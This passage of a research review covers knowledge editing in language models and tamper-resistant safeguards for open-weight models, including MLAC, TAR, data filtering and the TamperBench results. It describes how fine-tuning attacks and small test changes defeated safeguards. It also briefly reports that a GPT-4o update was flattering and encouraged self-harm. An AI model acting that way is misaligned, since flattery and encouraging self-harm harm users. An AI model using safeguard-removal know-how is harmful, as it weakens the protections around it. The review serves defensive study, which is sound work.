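K and V are the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of the facts to preserve. ROME corresponds to a very large λ₁, which forces the model to adopt the new fact exactly. AlphaEdit (2025) corresponds to a very large λ₂, which prioritizes preserving the old facts. MEMIT balances the two and can insert thousands of facts at once.

The reported scores for all these methods were excellent, but the standard test was too lenient. It supplied the correct earlier tokens as the model generated its answer, and it cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write until they stopped on their own and used another language model to grade the results. MEND's edit success on one question-answering dataset dropped from 0.967 to 0.288 on Llama-2-7b-chat and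 from 0.977 to 0.719 on Mistral-7b. Some failed answers began correctly and then went wrong. For example, after an edit with the target "April 1st", a model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. MEND's success rate and its accuracy on unrelated questions both fell to zero. This was a harsh test for a method designed for one edit or a single batch, but ROME and MEMIT also came close to zero. A form of fine-tuning did best, with an average of about 0.40, though on Llama-2 it preserved only 7 per cent of unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues did not test SERAC, but they did test GRACE, which also stores edits outside the original weights. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but made only about 2 per cent of the edits successfully, so storing edits separately does not guarantee that they work.

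Newer methods work for many more edits. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, although inserting 10,000 facts in one batch still worked. In the worst case, the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number if the method only tries to protect them. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running summary of all earlier keys, so that each new update matches the result of a single batch. With this method, Qwen3-8B gave 91.3 per cent of the new answers after 10,000 edits, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent between the 1,000th edit and the last. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of rephrased questions, and only 8.8 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's unrelated questions were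 the same as before editing.

*HiEdit* (2026) found strong results even after 20,000 successive edits, again with standard measures. Results were less encouraging in the instruction-following tests of *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), where the paper's own new method scored 67.3 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2 per cent after 40. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends heavily on how it is tested afterwards.

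A model should also update facts that follow from an edit. A footballer who changes clubs gets a new home stadium but not a new nationality. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the related facts changed as they should, but so did 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. By contrast, *SUIT* (2025) reported a perfect score on one test of preservation in 100 single edits with AlphaEdit, but the edited model drew the logical consequences of an edit only 21 per cent of the time.

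*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) addressed this weakness in MEND by training the editor on questions whose answers follow from the new fact, instead of on rephrasings. On questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, a small Llama model scored 9.2 per cent before editing, 8.2 per cent with standard MEND and 22.4 per cent with PropMEND. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt gave the same 22.4 per cent. On a second dataset built around well-known places and people, PropMEND reached 64.0 per cent on familiar kinds of questions but only 17.7 per cent when both the entities and the relations were new to the editor.

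A model may also retain the old answer after an edit. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and then asked the model to choose between its old and new answers. With an editor called RLEdit, the model produced the new answer 72.5 per cent of the time when it wrote freely but chose it only 41.9 per cent of the time. AlphaEdit did better, at 78.0 and 79.4 per cent respectively. Correcting a bad edit with another edit does not reliably restore the model to its earlier state, however. When the researchers replaced the new facts with false ones and then restored the new facts, AlphaEdit's multiple-choice score reached only 56.8 per cent.

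### Is editing a dependable safety fix?

Editing is not yet a reliable way to remove unsafe behaviour. The evaluations above mostly test edits to facts, which are relatively easy because each fact has a known right answer and a limited number of natural phrasings. A request for help with a weapon can be phrased in many more ways, and the person making it may keep rewording it until one version works. A weight edit that changes the answers to only 49 per cent of rephrased questions would offer little protection against that person, and if the old answer can still be recovered, the edit has not removed the dangerous knowledge.

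Something like SERAC is a better option for a company that hosts its model, because users cannot bypass the scope classifier by running the base model themselves. Even so, SERAC's classifier missed about one in seven of the hard in-scope questions in QA-hard, which were not written to evade it. Such a system could be one layer of defence among several. Weight editing is better suited to small factual corrections that are made together in one batch and tested by having the model write free-form answers.

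## Self-destructing models: making harmful retraining expensive

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, can retrain it for purposes its developers never intended. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to make this harder. The paper is the fullest published statement on misuse that bears Finn's name, though she is the last of five authors and the views are joint. They worried about misuses such as a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents, or a rogue group adapting an image recognition model to guide armed drones.

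### Why the parameters should be a last defence

Henderson and colleagues reviewed the existing ways to prevent misuse and found that each has a gap once a model's parameters are public. Export controls limit who can buy the chips for training a large model from scratch, but adapting a finished model takes far less hardware. Access rules fail when someone leaks the model, as happened with Llama, which Meta had given only to approved applicants. A company that hosts its model can cut off a customer, but it has to monitor use constantly, and this achieves little if an equally capable open model exists. Licences that prohibit harmful uses restrain only people against whom a court can enforce them.

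Technical safeguards have gaps too. Users of an open model can switch off a filter that runs alongside it. Training the model itself to refuse harmful requests is more robust, but further training can undo it. Someone had already trained an open model, GPT-J, on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post there.

Open models are easier to audit and study, and Henderson and colleagues feared that regulators would restrict them if people kept adapting them for harm. They proposed making the parameters themselves as harmless as possible, as an additional layer of protection in case everything else fails. They did not conclude that developers should stop releasing models.

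### Task blocking and how to measure it

Task blocking means training a model so that adapting it to a chosen harmful task takes as many resources as starting from scratch, while the model remains useful for other tasks. Henderson and colleagues call the result a self-destructing model, though it doesn't delete anything. Unlike model editing, which changes a model's behavior at release, task blocking concerns how the model behaves after someone else trains it further.

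Suppose an adversary has n labelled examples of the harmful task. The value of the released model to that person is

E_n(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n))

Here D_n is the set of examples, θ the released parameters, and θ_r random parameters in the same kind of network. A fine-tuning procedure f includes choices such as the learning rate, and M is the score on the harmful task after fine-tuning. The maximum represents an adversary who tries many procedures and keeps the best result.

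Suppose, hypothetically, that with 100 examples the adversary reaches 60 per cent accuracy from random parameters and 85 per cent from an ordinary released model. Starting from the released model therefore adds 25 points. If task blocking lowers the second figure to 61 per cent, the released model adds only 1 point. Ideally, it would add nothing or reduce accuracy.

When examples are plentiful, even a randomly initialized model may eventually learn the task, and starting from the released model mainly saves computing time. Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure for that saving but did not test it.

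### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

The team's algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack during training. In the inner loop, a simulated adversary fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for K steps, which produces parameters θ_1 to θ_K. In the outer loop, the algorithm adjusts the original parameters θ to reduce

L_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ_k L_h(θ_k)

L_h is the loss on the harmful task. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss at every stage of the simulated attack. L_d is the loss on a task the developer wants to keep. Without L_d, the algorithm could raise L_h by ruining the whole network.

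The outer loop also trains the simulated adversary's learning rate and output layer to make its attack work, so the model learns to resist more than a weak adversary.

On tasks with two possible answers, a model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but an adversary could get the right answer just by reversing it. For these tasks, MLAC therefore lets the simulated adversary rescale or reverse the model's outputs before calculating the loss. The adversary can then always give both answers equal probability, which has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), so the algorithm can raise the loss to that level but no further.

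MLAC reverses the aim of MAML, Finn's earlier method for fast learning. It looks for a starting point from which training on the harmful task gets stuck.

### The experiment with biographies

The team tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million parameters, using a collection of professional biographies. They aimed to keep the model able to identify each person's profession while blocking it from learning to identify their gender. Gender stood in for personal traits that a repressive state might want to extract from text. With the original pronouns, even a random model learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, so the team replaced them all with "they" and "their".

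After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, the researchers tried to retrain the model as an adversary might. They tested up to 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of data. They chose the settings using the full evaluation set, which a real adversary with few examples would not have. The blocked model still did about as badly as a random one at every amount of data they tried.

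An older method, which Edwards and Storkey introduced in 2015, had no visible effect on the adversary's results. It removes information about the unwanted task from the model's current representations but does not simulate later fine-tuning, so the simulation seems to have been essential. Sixteen inner steps of simulation were enough to keep adversaries close to the random level, even when they trained for up to 1,000 steps.

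The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny. But MLAC had already trained it on that task, so this doesn't show that a blocked model would adapt well to new, legitimate tasks. That matters because adaptability is one of the main reasons to release a foundation model.

Henderson and colleagues called the work a first step. They tested one small model and one pair of tasks, and their adversaries used only ordinary fine-tuning. The method also requires developers to know the harm in advance and collect examples of it, which can be risky. They warned against overconfidence and expected adversaries to find ways around some of the defences.

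### Larger models and a failed retest

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model nearly 2,000 times the size of BERT-tiny. Its method, TAR, also trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, but with an approximation that uses less compute and avoids MAML's second derivatives.

TAR also has a different outer objective from MLAC. When the team maximised the adversary's loss, as MLAC does, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all words after an attack. This eventually held back the simulated adversary for the whole attack.

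The team then ran up to 26 attacks, typically of 500 steps each, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. In the table, the first figure is the average score on these questions after the attacks, and the second is the score on other subjects before the attacks.

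| Subject | No defence | Adapted MLAC | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 / 67.3 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 35.2 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 / 68.2 | 33.6 / 47.8 | 27.1 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 / 68.2 | 35.1 / 36.0 | 28.6 / 60.7 |

TAR kept the scores much closer to random guessing than MLAC did, but lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. MLAC gave some protection but lowered those other scores far more. Tamirisa and colleagues had to adapt MLAC from a method for small classifiers, so a better version may be possible. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

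Even TAR's better results did not hold up when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested it in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Henderson, by then at Princeton, was the last author. The paper also retested RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. Small changes to the original tests defeated both defences. TAR's biosecurity score rose above 60 per cent, close to that of the undefended model, which indicated that TAR had never removed the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

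The original tests had also missed side effects. One version of TAR's model was overly cautious about harmless biology questions, yet it answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

Qi and colleagues criticised averaging over many attacks, most of them variations on the same procedure, because an adversary needs only one attack that works. They suggested that developers make narrower claims, like the rating for a burglary-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

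### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter was a keyword search that removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A second version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the keyword search would have removed from the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

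The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this, though no combination of defences withstood every attack.

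Filtering training documents also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, while a model can produce toxic language without any rare knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports similar selectivity. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting other proteins.

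The newest defence adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest.

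Suppression barely affected performance on general text but hurt performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, more. On medical questions, its advantage over a filter that removes individual tokens disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts ordinary medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models for expert knowledge of biological threats.

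Neither result comes close to showing that task blocking meets its original goal, which is to make harmful retraining require as much from an adversary as training from scratch. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of those used to train the model originally. For *Deep Ignorance* the figure is about 0.06 per cent, although the test stopped at that point.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

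In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its previous score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached more than 0.74. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from 0.45 to about 0.18.

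Some defences did better against deliberately weakened attacks. With a method called Booster, for example, one model's harmfulness score after such an attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Such defences could be useful against accidents, because even well-meant fine-tuning weakened the models' safeguards. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, so their results are not evidence against filtering.

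Another 2026 benchmark, *TamperTest*, tracks a model's behaviour throughout retraining instead of only before and after. This shows whether a safeguard fails at once or wears down slowly.

### Should developers rely on these methods?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning. Tamper resistance can only make harmful retraining require more resources, so its value depends on whether that would stop anyone.

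Computing costs alone probably would not deter an attacker. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 retraining steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The comparatively harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material that researchers use for such tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous data would require scarcer expertise. This is a good argument for filtering as protection against amateurs, but a much weaker one for filtering as protection against a state laboratory that already employs the experts.

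Another argument for these safeguards is that without them, developers may release fewer models openly. Open weights let outside researchers study powerful models, and they reduce the concentration of power in a few companies. If safeguards can make some releases safer, regulators have an option between unrestricted release and no release.

Self-destructing models share a problem that Henderson and colleagues raised about access rules. A developer can block a harmful task in its own model, but an adversary can choose an equally capable model from someone else. Blocking therefore requires wide adoption, and it can't stop misuse of unprotected models that people have already downloaded.

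Developers also cannot recall a flawed open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. An open model's defences therefore have to withstand methods that people invent after its release, and the retest of TAR shows how badly a developer's own tests can overestimate those defences.

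Legitimate users also bear some of the burden. Filtering out a whole field is easiest when few people need it, but the knowledge needed to attack computer systems overlaps heavily with that needed to defend them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate such closely related abilities.

On this evidence, filtering is a worthwhile precaution for narrow areas of dangerous knowledge. No current defence justifies releasing a model that would be unacceptably dangerous without it. A developer can get a more realistic estimate of the risk by having independent testers try to retrain the model for harm before release. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which the developer offers limited access before publishing the weights, so that it can still withdraw the model if problems appear.
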